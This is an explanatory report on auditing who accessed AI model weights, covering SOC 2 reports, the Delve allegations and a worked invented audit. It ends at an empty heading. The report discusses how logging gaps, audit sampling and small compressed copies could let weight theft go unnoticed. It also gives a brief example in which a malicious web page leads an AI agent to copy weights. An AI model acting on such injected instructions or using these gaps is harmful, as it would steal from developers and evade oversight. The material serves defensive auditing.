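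In December 2020, Sharp used his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data. According to the department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023), he altered the company's log retention policies and other files to conceal his actions. He also changed the names of session files to make coworkers appear responsible. In January 2021, he joined the team responding to the breach and, while on it, anonymously demanded a ransom of about $1.9 million. The company refused to pay.

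Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023 to intentionally damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. In May 2023, a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay about $1.6 million in restitution.

Separation of duties is the control that would have mattered most. Sharp needed some access to the cloud systems for his job, so separating the logs from his other responsibilities might not have stopped the download. But if the company had also sent its logs to storage that other people controlled, a change to the retention policies in his own systems would not have erased that copy. An alert to someone else about the change could have exposed him sooner. The Justice Department's accounts do not describe which of these controls the company had. Integrity validation could have revealed missing or altered log files, but it would not have restored them.

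An outside reviewer who asked the company for its access records in January 2021 might have received an export from the team that included Sharp. Reviewers should therefore find out who prepares the evidence and compare those names with the list of people who could have accessed the model weights.

### When the company itself is the suspect

Separation of duties protects against a single dishonest employee. It fails if two people collude, for example an engineer who copies the weights and a log administrator who deletes the record. It also fails if a senior manager orders staff to ignore the controls. AS 2201 states that collusion and management override can defeat internal controls, and that safeguards can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

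Management override is hard to detect because an improper change may still have all the required paperwork. Suppose an executive at the invented developer learns of a theft and wants to hide it. The executive asks for a shorter retention period for the logs "to save storage costs", another manager approves the request, and an engineer tests the new setting before applying it. A reviewer would find a request, an approval and a test, and could conclude that the control had worked.

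Tests of controls are weaker evidence when the suspicion concerns the company's leaders. The developer's controls are useful evidence of whether a contractor secretly copied the weights, because the contractor probably did not run those controls. They are less useful for finding out whether the developer is hiding a theft, because the people under suspicion choose the administrators, approve the changes and can dismiss anyone who objects. The problem is worse at small companies, where senior managers often carry out controls themselves.

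Auditing standards require auditors to respond to this risk even if nobody has accused the company of wrongdoing. Under AS 2110, they must treat management override as a fraud risk in every audit. When they discuss how fraud could happen, they must set aside any belief that the managers are honest. They also look for incentives. For example, a developer that is about to sell shares or sign a large government contract has an obvious reason to conceal a theft.

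AS 2110 tells auditors to question people outside senior management, because managers are often in the best position to commit fraud. For an access log, the reviewer could interview the engineers who run the storage servers without their managers present. AS 2201 tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them. A reviewer could ask for a log export without notice, or wait until arriving to choose which server to test.

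Auditors focus particularly on controls over unusual transactions and late changes to the financial accounts. The equivalent in a logging system might be a change that exempts a single user account from logging, or one made at night and reversed the next morning. Auditors also examine whether the board's audit committee, the directors who oversee financial reporting, monitors management. An AI developer could send alerts about logging changes to a director who does not report to the chief executive.

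AS 2201 lists fraud by senior managers, whatever the amount, as a sign of a serious weakness in a company's controls. If an executive falsified even one row of the log, the reviewer would therefore have to reconsider every other record from that executive's staff.

These measures help, but evidence outside the company's control is probably more useful than all of them. If an outside firm holds a copy of the log or its daily chain values, an executive can't change earlier entries undetected. But if an executive has logging turned off before the weights are copied, the outside firm's copy won't show it. Only a record made by someone else, such as the network company's list of large transfers, could then reveal the copying.

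## How SOC 2 auditors handle access logs

An accounting firm may already have tested some of a developer's controls for a SOC 2 report, so an outside reviewer may not have to start from scratch. How much the reviewer can learn about a weight-access log from that report depends on which systems and controls it covers and how carefully the auditor tested them.

### From management's assertion to the opinion

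The company first defines the system the report will cover, such as a product and the servers that run it. It describes this system and lists its controls. The company's managers then sign an assertion that the description is fair and that the controls meet the trust services criteria, the AICPA's general requirements for security and related matters. The service auditor gathers evidence about these claims and gives an opinion.

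Most SOC 2 reports go only to customers, business partners and others who know enough about the system to understand them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has made one public. Its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* covers the platform on which it runs these tests. METR holds AI developers' secrets, including the existence and performance of unreleased models, although it is not a developer itself.

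The report contains the auditor's opinion, the managers' assertion, a description of the platform, and a list of criteria and controls. METR is responsible for the completeness and accuracy of the description, which its managers vouch for "to the best of our knowledge and belief". The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that the description followed the AICPA's rules and that METR had designed its controls suitably, "in all material respects". An auditor who finds a serious problem can qualify the opinion by stating an exception to it.

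In a SOC 2 examination, the auditor gives an opinion on one system and one set of controls, and a reader has to find out which system and controls the opinion covers. Companies often advertise that they are "SOC 2 compliant", but SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026).

### Type 1 and type 2

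A type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. METR's report is type 1 and describes its controls as of August 1, 2025, although the auditor signed it on December 16.

The opinion in a type 1 report is conditional. Insight Assurance concluded that METR's controls would meet the criteria if they operated effectively and if AWS, which hosts the platform, applied the controls METR expects of it. For example, METR lists a quarterly check of who has access to its systems. The opinion supports the claim that this check is a sensible control, but not that anyone carried it out in a given quarter. For a type 2 report, the auditor would ask for evidence that the checks took place during the period the report covers.

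METR also commits to removing departing employees' access within three days. A type 2 auditor would select some departures and compare the date each employee left with the date their access was removed. The result would depend on where the list of departures came from, as with the payroll and ticketing lists described earlier.

A type 2 report is therefore much more useful to someone who wants to rely on a log, if the report covers the right months. In the invented example, the developer turned off logging on one server from August 11 to 15 without approval. Neither a type 1 report dated July 1 nor a type 2 report for January to June could have covered this.

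Even a type 2 report covering August could easily miss the change, because a SOC 2 auditor usually tests approvals across the whole system. Suppose the invented developer made 2,000 changes of all kinds during the year, and only this one lacked approval. If the auditor tested 25 of them at random, the chance of picking the unapproved one would be 1.25% (25 ÷ 2,000). Even a properly done audit would therefore probably report no exceptions.

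### The criteria that bear on access logs

Each criterion's number begins with "CC", for "common criteria". METR's report uses criteria from 2017, with guidance the AICPA revised in 2022. The AICPA has since proposed updates and is accepting comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

CC2.1 is the criterion most closely related to whether reports are complete and accurate, because it requires a company to use "relevant, quality information" to run its controls. The CC6 series covers access, including how a company approves new users, limits what they can do and removes their access when they leave. The CC7 series covers monitoring and security incident response, and CC8.1 covers changes to systems.

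The table pairs some of these criteria with controls from METR's report. The last column shows what a hypothetical developer with the same controls could still miss.

| Criterion | What it requires | One of METR's controls | What the invented developer could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC2.1 | Good information for running controls | A tool for managing logs | Accesses on a server that sends no records to the tool |
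| CC6.1 | Security measures that protect information from unauthorized access | Unique usernames and passwords, or security keys | A colleague who borrows an engineer's password |
| CC6.3 | Access that fits people's roles, with separation of duties considered | Quarterly checks of access | An account that gains and loses access between checks |
| CC6.7 | Limits on sending, moving and removing information | Encryption of confidential data sent over public networks | An encrypted copy of the weights sent by an approved account |
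| CC7.2 | Monitoring for signs of attacks and errors | Alerts when activity passes a set threshold | Copying that stays below the threshold |
| CC8.1 | Approval and testing of changes | Approval before a change takes effect | An approved change that turns off the logging of reads |

CC6.7 seems the most relevant to stolen weights because it covers the removal of information. The controls METR lists under it are encryption of portable devices, central management of mobile devices and secure transmission. These protect data from an outsider who finds a laptop or intercepts a transfer. They would do little to stop an insider who is allowed to read a file from sending it elsewhere, although controls under other criteria might.

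None of the criteria in the table specifically requires a company to record every read of a file. METR lists the same control under CC2.1, CC7.1 and CC7.2: it uses a log management tool to identify events that could affect its security. An auditor could confirm that the tool exists and that staff respond to its alerts without finding out whether every server sends records to it.

According to the description of METR's platform, its logs record the source and destination addresses, the username and the time. If the invented developer's log had only these four fields, a reviewer could see that an engineer connected to a storage server on August 14, but not which file the engineer opened or whether the server refused the request.

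### Why the auditor may never look at the log

The criteria are general because they have to fit payroll processors and hospitals' software suppliers as well as AI companies. Each company chooses its own controls to meet them, so two companies can meet the same criterion in very different ways. The auditor can object if a company's controls are inadequate.

The auditor then usually tests those controls rather than checking every event they are supposed to catch. Suppose the invented developer lists this control under CC7.2: "Security staff investigate alerts about unusual access to model weights within one business day." The system raised 80 alerts during the period. The auditor selects 20 and finds that staff investigated each one on time.

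This is good evidence that the staff respond to alerts, but it is almost no evidence about accesses that did not trigger one. If the contractor's copy on August 14 was missing from the log, the system could not have used the log to raise an alert about it, and the copy would not be among the 80. The auditor could complete the test without opening the 50,000-row log.

The test would be more useful if the invented developer chose a different control, such as comparing its access log with the network company's list of large transfers every week and investigating any differences. The auditor would then have to check whether staff made these comparisons and what they did about missing rows. An outside reviewer who wants evidence that the log is complete would do well to ask the developer to add a control like this before the next SOC 2 period begins.

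### Two kinds of company-produced information

Linford & Co distinguishes the information a company uses to run a control, which it calls "information used by the company" (IUC), from the information an auditor uses to test that control, which it calls IPE. Both are company-produced information in the sense used so far, since the auditor ends up relying on both, but they differ in who has to check the information first.

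The access lists that managers check and sign are of the first kind. The company needs its own way to make sure these lists are complete, and the auditor then examines what the company did.

Linford & Co suggests that the manager check whether known users appear on the list, compare some users' roles with the source system, and learn how the report was set up and how its logic changes. Looking for known users is the weakest of these checks. Suppose 140 accounts can read the invented model's weights, but a filter removes nine contractors, so the list has 131. The manager looks for 30 close colleagues, none of them contractors, and finds them all, so the check passes. Comparing the list with the system's own count of 140 would show that nine accounts are missing.

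The auditor uses the second kind to select items or to check settings. Linford & Co's examples include lists of new employees, departures, system changes and administrators. The auditor has to work with the company to establish that the list is complete.

The list an auditor uses to select users for testing is easy to confuse with the list a manager reviewed when the two look alike. To test the hypothetical developer's September access review, an auditor might obtain a new list of users in October, watch an employee export it, and confirm that it contains all 140 accounts. The auditor can then select users to test from the October list, but still doesn't know whether the manager had a complete list in September. To find out, the auditor needs the September file and the settings that produced it.

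How much auditors test is partly a matter of judgment. Linford & Co says the AICPA's guidance on professional skepticism leaves room for interpretation. It also warns against testing too many reports and advises focusing on those behind the controls that matter to the examination. That is reasonable for an ordinary SOC 2 examination, but auditors will give a weight-access log little attention if no control in the examination depends on it.

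### How a type 2 report describes these tests

A type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and results for each control. But auditors often cover the reliability of company-produced lists in one general paragraph, where they might explain that they inspected queries, watched exports or compared lists with the source system, depending on the list. A reader then can't tell which of these checks the auditor did for a particular list.

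An invented entry for the quarterly access review shows how much the wording matters:

| Version of the invented entry | The auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Inspected the September review and confirmed that a manager had signed it | No exceptions noted |
| Detailed | Inspected the September review, read the query behind the user list, and matched its 140 accounts to the permissions that the system recorded that day | No exceptions noted |

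Both versions give the same result, but only the detailed one gives evidence that the manager had the right list. The auditor who wrote the brief version may have done the same work without recording it, so a reviewer relying on the entry should ask the auditor what they did.

The column of results also deserves more attention than the opinion, because an auditor can find exceptions, such as two late access removals in a sample of 25, and still give a favorable opinion if other controls make up for them. A developer that quotes only the opinion would leave out any such exceptions, which an outside reviewer most needs to see.

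### What a report leaves out

METR's report covers its production platform, which it uses for real work. The scope includes stored logs, databases and the systems that deploy new code. It excludes developer sandboxes (where engineers try things out), non-production accounts, and any systems, people or data that support the service only indirectly.

If the invented developer limited its report in the same way, the report would not cover the second copy of its weights, on a test machine. That copy would be just as valuable to a thief as the one on the main servers.

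The report also leaves out AWS's services, which auditors call "carving out" the provider, so Insight Assurance did not examine AWS's controls. METR lists two controls that it expects AWS to operate: the physical security of the data centers and the destruction of old equipment. But METR also uses AWS to manage permissions and for some of its logging. A reader who wants assurance about those services would need AWS's own SOC 2 report, which METR reviews every year.

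Some SOC 2 reports also make the customer responsible for certain controls. In a cloud provider's report, these would include the customer's choice of logging settings. METR's report requires no customer controls, perhaps because only METR uses the platform.

Systems change after the date of a report. METR disclosed that it had moved its main work from Vivaria, an older internal platform, to one based on Inspect, an open-source tool created by the UK AI Security Institute. A reader in 2026 would have to check how much of the earlier description still applied.

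### Do developers' reports cover model weights?

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer type 2 reports to business customers. OpenAI has described its report as covering the business versions of ChatGPT and its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Readers can't tell from a list of products whether the auditor tested access to stored weights. They need the system description and the list of controls, which companies normally share only under a confidentiality agreement.

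These products can't run without weights, so the system probably includes the servers that answer customers' requests and the copies of the weights on them. Any copies on the computers that train the models, in researchers' storage or in backups are less certain to be included, because the developer could treat them all as separate from the service it sells.

A SOC 2 report is most likely to omit the developer's newest model. The report covers services to customers, so it might leave out a model that has not been released, even though that model's weights may be the developer's most valuable.

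SOC 2 reports are mainly meant to reassure customers about services that handle their data, whereas model weights belong to the developer. Several of METR's controls refer to customer data, including one on encrypting stored data and one on dividing up the network. A developer that copied this wording could satisfy its auditor without ever mentioning weights.

An outside reviewer can resolve most of this with a list of every place where the developer stores the weights, marked to show which ones the SOC 2 report covers. The developer would produce that list too, so the reviewer would have to test whether it is complete.

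### The AICPA's February warning

In 2026, people in the profession questioned whether auditors had always done the work their reports described. This section has so far assumed that they had.

*Promises of 'fast and easy'*, a February article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, quoted members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group. They were worried about vendors of SOC 2 preparation software that promise results within weeks or even hours and refer customers to accounting firms. Terry O'Brien, a director at the firm Schellman, said of some template-based reports that "you can compare any five" and they are identical except for the client's logo. According to the article, rushed auditors may also rely too heavily on asking the client questions.

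The people quoted work for competitors of the cheap, fast firms, so they stand to gain from this argument. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 examinations more accessible and efficient. The tools can improve evidence, for instance by collecting data directly from a client's systems instead of through screenshots. The article did not accuse any named vendor or firm of faking a report.

### The allegations against Delve

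A more specific accusation came in March against Delve, a startup that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar checks. In *Delve* (2026), DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a former customer, alleged that Delve produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for them. The allegations rest largely on draft reports linked from a spreadsheet that Delve had left public.

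DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. Some summaries describe this more broadly. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an article from the security research company IANS, refers to "nearly identical boilerplate language" in 493 of the 494. DeepDelver also claims that the reports were alike in many other ways, but the figure of 493 comes from a search for one sentence.

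The shared sentence is weak evidence of fraud because it came from the report's description of the company's system, and companies that use the same software may use the same template.

The test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 type 2 drafts had the same tests and conclusions. In every one, the reason given for not testing the deletion of departing customers' data was that no customer had left. If each company independently had a 95% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or less than two in a million. The drafts also shared a grammatical error in the conclusion about security incidents.

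DeepDelver also alleged that some drafts contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had supplied a description of its system. An auditor can't have examined a control before knowing what the system is. According to IANS's summary of the allegations, controls were marked effective despite missing evidence for access reviews and logging, which would matter most to an outside reviewer of a weight-access log.

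However, these files were drafts, according to an email that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, sent to customers and that DeepDelver reproduced. An auditor could in principle have replaced the standard text after doing the tests. The signed reports would show whether the text changed, and the working papers would show whether the auditors did the tests.

### Delve's denial and what followed

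In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied that it issues reports or fakes evidence. Delve said it gives auditors access to evidence and provides a draft report for customers to edit, and that independent licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It added that similar wording is expected when companies use standard controls, and that its templates came from auditors.

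This reasonably answers the point about the shared sentence, but it does not explain why drafts would contain identical test results. A template can properly leave a blank for a result, which then has to come from a test.

Delve then offered customers free repeat audits, formal engagement letters from auditors, and direct contact with the auditors. In April, Kaushik apologized in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. Delve had removed some audit firms from its network and stopped any automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik still rejected the allegations. He attributed them to an attacker who, he said, had bought Delve's service under false pretenses, stolen data, and mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots.

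The startup investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's other founder, Selin Kocalar, called this "parting ways".

None of these events is a finding that Delve or its auditors committed fraud. The AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. It will act against members if it finds that auditors broke professional standards, were unlicensed or had not enrolled in peer review. The repeat audits won't settle the matter either, because they can show whether a customer's controls work now but not whether an earlier auditor tested them.

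### Comparing five reports

Peer review is the accounting profession's main check on SOC 2 audits. Accountants from outside a firm examine a selection of its engagements and report on their quality. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance on SOC 2 that the AICPA gave peer reviewers in May 2026.

According to the guidance, examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a report can look sensible on its own and its faults may show only when it is compared with another client's. Reviewers should ask how the firm uses vendors' software, whether its timelines are realistic, and whether it adapts its work to each client.

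If the answers suggest a higher risk, the reviewer may select several engagements, often about five, led by different partners. The reviewer compares the reports with one another and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, controls, sample sizes and tests. If the firm did not follow professional standards in all material respects, its engagements are "nonconforming". This makes a bad peer review report more likely, and the firm may have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its completed work. AICPA staff planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews on June 1.

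Some similarity between reports is innocent. Two clients with the same weekly control might properly get the same number of tests, because many audit firms set standard sample sizes. Identical risk assessments for a hospital supplier and an AI developer would be much more suspicious, as would identical explanations of why a control could not be tested.

Comparing an auditor's reports is a good way to find copied work, but it is less likely to reveal untested lists. An auditor could write five different reports and accept the client's list of users each time without checking it. To catch this, the peer reviewer would have to look in the working papers for the query and settings used to produce each list, and for the auditor's comparison of the list with the source system.

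An outside reviewer with one developer's SOC 2 report can't compare it with four others from the same firm, but can ask the service auditor which systems supplied each list and how the auditor tested it. If the auditor can't say where the list of people with access to the weights came from, the reviewer should test that list again.

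## Testing a model-weight access log step by step

A reviewer can combine the tests described so far into one engagement that starts with a developer's claim and ends with a written conclusion. The tests of exports, samples and controls come from the auditing standards and guides already described. The sequence below, including the order of the steps and the wording of the conclusion, is a proposed application of audit practice, not an established procedure. Two publications deal with AI developers directly. One is RAND's report on securing weights, and the other is *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), written by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, for auditors of companies that train models. They cover what to log, how to look for unlisted copies, and how to keep programs' accounts apart from people's.

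This section uses a new version of the invented example. Faults from earlier sections, such as the server that stopped logging for five days in August, did not happen here unless this section mentions them.

### Making the claim exact

Suppose the invented developer announces that "only authorized staff have access to our weights". This could mean that nobody else is able to read the weights, or that nobody else has read them. A log can support only the second meaning, because it doesn't show who could have read the weights but didn't. If 140 accounts can read the weights and 96 appear in the log, the other 44 could still have read them on any day.

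The reviewer needs the history of permissions to find out who could read or copy the weights. RAND suggests that a developer defending against criminal groups and its own staff should let no more than 20 people copy the weights. A log that records copies by only 12 people would not show that the developer met this limit, because another 50 might have had permission to make copies but never used it.

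The reviewer therefore asks the fictional developer for a claim that a single event could disprove: only approved people and programs read or copied the weights of Model A from July 1 to September 30. The developer specifies that the dates are in UTC, that "approved" means a manager gave permission before the access, and that Model A includes any versions the developer has compressed or trained further.

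### What counts as access

The reviewer and the developer have to agree on which events count before anyone runs a query. The table gives a workable definition, with invented examples.

| Kind of access | Invented example | Why it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct read | An engineer's program opens a weight file | The program receives the numbers and could save them |
| Copy | Someone duplicates the files on another server or a portable drive | The new copy needs a log of its own |
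| Backup | A program copies the weights to a backup store every Sunday | Anyone who can restore the backup can obtain the model |
| Compressed version | A researcher makes a smaller version of the weights | It may work almost as well and have a different file name |
| Loading onto a server | A server reads the weights into memory to answer customers' questions | People who control the server may be able to read them there |
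| Use of a service account or AI agent | An engineer tells an agent to run a test that reads the weights | The row may name the program and not the engineer |

A customer who sends the model a question and receives text does not have access in this sense, because only the server reads the weights. People can try to imitate a model by collecting many of its answers, but RAND treats this as a separate kind of attack, and a weight-access log would not record it.

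Compressed versions matter because they are easier to steal. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could compress each weight to 4 bits and still have a model that performs well, and that even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities. Suppose the model in this example takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit version would take up 250 gigabytes, and a quarter of that version would take up 62.5 gigabytes. If the network company lists only transfers above 100 gigabytes, its list would omit a transfer of this partial copy.

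Small reads also count as access to the weights. RAND points out that code returning one weight at a time looks harmless, but someone could run it repeatedly until they had all the weights.

Copies may also leave without using a network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical drives. If a developer worked this way, a reviewer would need a record of who carried each drive, because the network company would have no data on these transfers.

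RAND's broader category, "sensitive interactions", also includes access to code or settings that affect the security of the weights. It makes sense to examine changes to that code and those settings when testing the controls, but not to count them as weight access. Otherwise the log would list people who edited a security setting alongside people who read the weights.

### What published guidance tells developers to log

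RAND describes five security levels. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 5 is meant to resist the top operations of the most capable states. Even level 1 includes a log of which account accessed the weights and when. At level 2, the developer records every sensitive interaction in a system that lets people add entries but not edit them. At level 4, hardware provides this protection, for example through a one-way connection that sends the logs to a separate network.

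The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that logs record both successful and failed attempts to access model weights. Each record should identify the event type, time, actor and source. Auditors should also confirm that the developer applies its logging rules to all its development, training and distribution systems, which would include the invented test machine.

This guidance offers much less on how to test whether the log is complete. RAND's descriptions of levels 1 to 4 include no such test. The omission is understandable, because RAND wrote the levels mainly to help developers protect weights and calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

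The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to check completeness by sampling training work, "model access trails" and distribution activities, and looking for missing entries. But its logging section does not specify which record to sample from or how to test an exported log. An auditor could follow the instruction by sampling rows from the log itself, so auditors still need the earlier rule of using an independent record to look for missing events.

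Other guidance on protecting weights offers less on logging. A separate RAND table of controls for model weights covers encryption, backups and physical security, but not access logs. None of the ten groups of controls in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues is for audit logs. However, the draft mainly lists what a developer must add to existing security standards, and it states that most of the controls in those standards are still necessary.

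### Finding every copy of the weights

The reviewer tests the list of storage locations before testing the log, because a log can be complete only for the locations it covers. RAND warns that a thief can take the weights from a poorly protected extra copy even if the developer's security is otherwise comprehensive.

The hypothetical developer lists 14 locations, and its log of 50,000 rows covers all 14. To test this list, the reviewer needs records that would show a copy even if nobody had listed it. The cloud provider's bills are useful because the provider charges for storage whether or not the security team knows what is in it. Deployment records also help, because software writes them when it sends a model to a server. The reviewer requests the bills directly from the provider so that the developer can't remove a line.

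The reviewer looks in the bills for any storage large enough to hold the model and asks what it contains. The deployment records then show which machines received the weights. Together, these records show 16 locations in the invented example, the 14 on the list and two others:

- a backup store in another region, which has its own log
- a test copy, which an engineer made in June to try out faster loading software

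Some published guidance supports testing the list of locations. RAND's level 2 requires developers either to prevent untracked copies or to search their networks for them regularly. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors compare a developer's inventory of models with its training logs and deployment systems. It suggests a similar comparison for caches (temporary copies that help servers load data faster), including those that hold weights. By contrast, the separate RAND table calls only for an inventory of "production" models, so a developer could follow it and still leave out the invented test copy.

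The reviewer can also check the places where weights are likely to be. RAND names five: training systems, research systems, the developer's internal services, its public services, and the premises of other organizations that run the model themselves. In the last case, the other organization may pay for the storage, so the reviewer would have to check contracts because the storage would not appear on the developer's bills. Thiergart and colleagues mention that studying how a model works internally requires direct access to its weights, so researchers who do this work are worth asking about extra copies.

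A list made in October may omit a copy that existed only in July. Monthly bills and records of approved copies help reveal such gaps. At RAND's level 3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve every full copy, and the developer records it. The reviewer can check that each approved copy is on the list of locations. However, like the tickets in the SOC 2 example, these records leave out the worst cases, which here are the copies that nobody approved.

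The reviewer could also search the developer's servers for files with the same hash as the original weights. This would find exact copies that had been renamed, but not compressed or encrypted copies, because their hashes would be different. Neither the search nor the bills would reveal a copy stored on a disconnected portable drive.

The invented developer's list missed two of 16 locations, so its way of keeping the list is unreliable. The reviewer should find out why it missed them before continuing. If the developer never asks engineers about test machines, those machines may hold more copies, and the reviewer should search all of them. Here, the search finds no others.

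### Checking that logging was on

The reviewer needs to know whether the system was recording reads and copies at each of the 16 locations on each of the 92 days. The current setting shows only whether logging is on now, so the reviewer obtains the history of changes to that setting. The reviewer also counts the rows per day as a second check.

In the invented example, logging was on throughout the period at the original 14 locations and at the backup store. The engineer turned off read logging for the test copy on August 1 to save money and turned it back on at the end of August 23, so the reviewer has a log of the test copy for 69 days and none for the other 23.

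The percentage of time logged understates the risk from this gap. Sixteen locations over 92 days make 1,472 location-days, and logging was on for 1,449 of them, or 98.4%. But a thief needs only one unlogged day at one location, and an employee planning a theft who knew about the gap would have chosen it.

Other records can reduce the doubt about the 23 days. The invented machine's sign-in records show that three approved engineers used it in that time. The network company's list shows no large transfer from the machine, which makes it less likely that someone took all the weights at once. But sign-in records do not show which files the engineers opened, and the list would omit a small compressed copy. The reviewer therefore still treats the 23 days as unlogged.

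Logging can also fail while the setting is on. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that the developer receives alerts when logging drops or stops. The reviewer asks for all such alerts from July to September and checks whether staff recovered the missing records. The reviewer also tests whether the alerts work, because if they don't, logging could have failed without triggering one.

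### Exporting three logs and testing the controls

The reviewer watches an employee export the logs, checking the query, dates and row counts as described earlier. The invented engagement now has three logs to export:

| Invented log | Rows |
|---|---|
| The original 14 locations | 50,000 |
| The backup store | 1,500 |
| The test copy, for 69 days | 2,070 |
| Total | 53,570 |

The total counts some accesses twice. When the backup program copies a weight file, one log records a read from the main storage and another records a write to the backup store. In this invented example, 1,400 events appear twice. The duplicates are useful because each log can confirm part of the other. If the backup store had received 100 files but the main log had no record of a program reading them, the reviewer would know that the main log was missing rows.

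Next, the reviewer compares the logs with independent records. All 400 transfers on the network company's list have matching rows. Logs of encryption key use can provide another comparison. RAND expects developers to encrypt their weights and keep the keys in a dedicated system, and the Cloud Security Alliance expects them to log the use of those keys. If a server has to request a key before it can read the weights, each request should have a matching read in the access log.

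A program can match all the requests, but the comparison has limits. A server may keep a key and read the weights many times after one request. The same administrators may also control both logs, which would make the key log not very independent. The engineer in the invented example never encrypted the test copy, so there are no key requests to examine for the 23 days it went unlogged.

The reviewer must also test the controls over each logging system separately. At the invented developer, a central team runs the log of the original 14 locations, and only its members can change the settings. The engineer who made the test copy could both read the weights on the test machine and turn off its log, so good controls over the central log don't show that the test machine's log is reliable. For the 69 days when the test machine's logging was on, the reviewer relies on the copy of each log row that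 the machine automatically sent to the central team.

### Who was behind the 18,400 service-account rows

The main log has 31,600 rows for people's accounts and 18,400 for service accounts. A row for a service account identifies the program whose credentials opened the file, but not the person who started the program or used its key.

The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that a developer's inventory of accounts distinguishes people, service accounts and AI agents, and that automated systems do not create temporary credentials that nobody manages. Auditors can use this inventory to find out who is responsible for each service account, what it does and who can obtain its key.

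The reviewer then compares the log with records of those jobs. Suppose the invented model consists of 100 weight files, so a program that reads the whole model once creates 100 rows. The number of jobs predicts how many rows there should be:

| Purpose of the account (invented) | Rows in the log | Jobs in other records | Rows explained | Rows unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the model onto servers | 12,400 | 124 server starts | 12,400 | 0 |
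| Further training and testing | 4,000 | 40 jobs, each naming an engineer | 4,000 | 0 |
| Weekly backup | 1,400 | 13 scheduled runs | 1,300 | 100 |
| AI agent | 600 | 5 tasks traced to an engineer | 500 | 100 |
| Total | 18,400 | | 18,200 | 200 |

The reviewer should match times and machines as well as totals, since errors in the totals could cancel out.

#### AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a model decides what actions to take to complete a task, such as which commands to run. Agents make it harder to identify the person responsible because, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), logs often do not distinguish an agent's actions from those of the user it is working for. Some of the 31,600 rows for people in the invented log might therefore record agents working under engineers' accounts. The reviewer should ask which engineers let agents use their accounts,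 and look for accounts that read files all night without a break.

Developers can avoid the problem by giving each agent credentials that identify both the agent and the person who authorized it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes how a system can then record both in the same log entry.

Even this may not be enough if one agent passes work to another. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which then obtains sensitive data. The log names the second agent but does not show that the first one started the task. The paper measures this problem with "attribution completeness", the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain of responsibility.

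The invented developer has this problem with one of its agent's six tasks. On September 9, another agent told it to test the model, and the developer has since deleted the instructing agent's records. The reviewer can trace 500 of the 600 rows to an engineer, so attribution completeness is about 83%. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no system in commercial use can determine who authorized the final action in a chain of delegations between agents. The developer might have done better to keep the instructing agent's records for as long as the access log.

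A record of who started a task does not show that the person wanted everything the agent did. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that a malicious document can contain instructions that lead an agent to act in ways its user never intended. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to measure how quickly the model loads, and malicious instructions on a web page might cause the agent to copy the weights. The log would correctly link the copy to an approved agent and engineer, even though nobody had approved the copying.

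The claim should therefore state whether approval applies to an account or to a particular task. If it applies only to the account, the tricked agent's copy would satisfy the claim. If it applies to the task, the reviewer has to compare the engineer's instructions with the files the agent read. The second version is harder to test but much closer to what most readers would understand by "approved". The invented developer's approvals cover only accounts, and the conclusion has to make this clear.

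### Following up the exceptions

A program compares every row of the log with the developer's approvals, including their start and end dates. In the invented example, it flags 46 rows for people's accounts. Forty belong to an engineer who changed her name in August and appears under her old name in the approval records. Her employee number is the same in the log and the approval records.

The other six rows show an engineer reading the weights on September 3, although his approval seems to have expired on August 31. His manager says she renewed it on August 28. The reviewer does not accept a letter the manager writes in October as proof, because she could write it even if she had not renewed the approval in time. The approval system contains a renewal entry from August 28, and its change history shows that nobody edited the entry later. The list the developer gave the reviewer was out of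 date.

The 100 unexplained backup rows are from the night of Monday, July 20, when no backup was due. An engineer says he ran the program by hand after a disk warning. The reviewer finds the warning in the maintenance records, and the backup store's own log shows the same 100 files arriving that night. This makes the explanation convincing, but a program can read a file once and send it to two places, so the reviewer also checks how much data left the machine and finds enough for only one copy.

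The invented developer has no record of who started the task behind the 100 agent rows from September 9. The agent's account had approval, so the rows do not contradict the claim. But the reviewer can't tell whether an approved person started the task, so the reviewer reports the rows as an exception, just as an auditor would report an approval that a company could not find.

The auditor should report this exception, even though the other 53,470 rows raised no lasting concern, because these 100 rows are enough for one complete read of the invented model.

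### From the evidence to the conclusion

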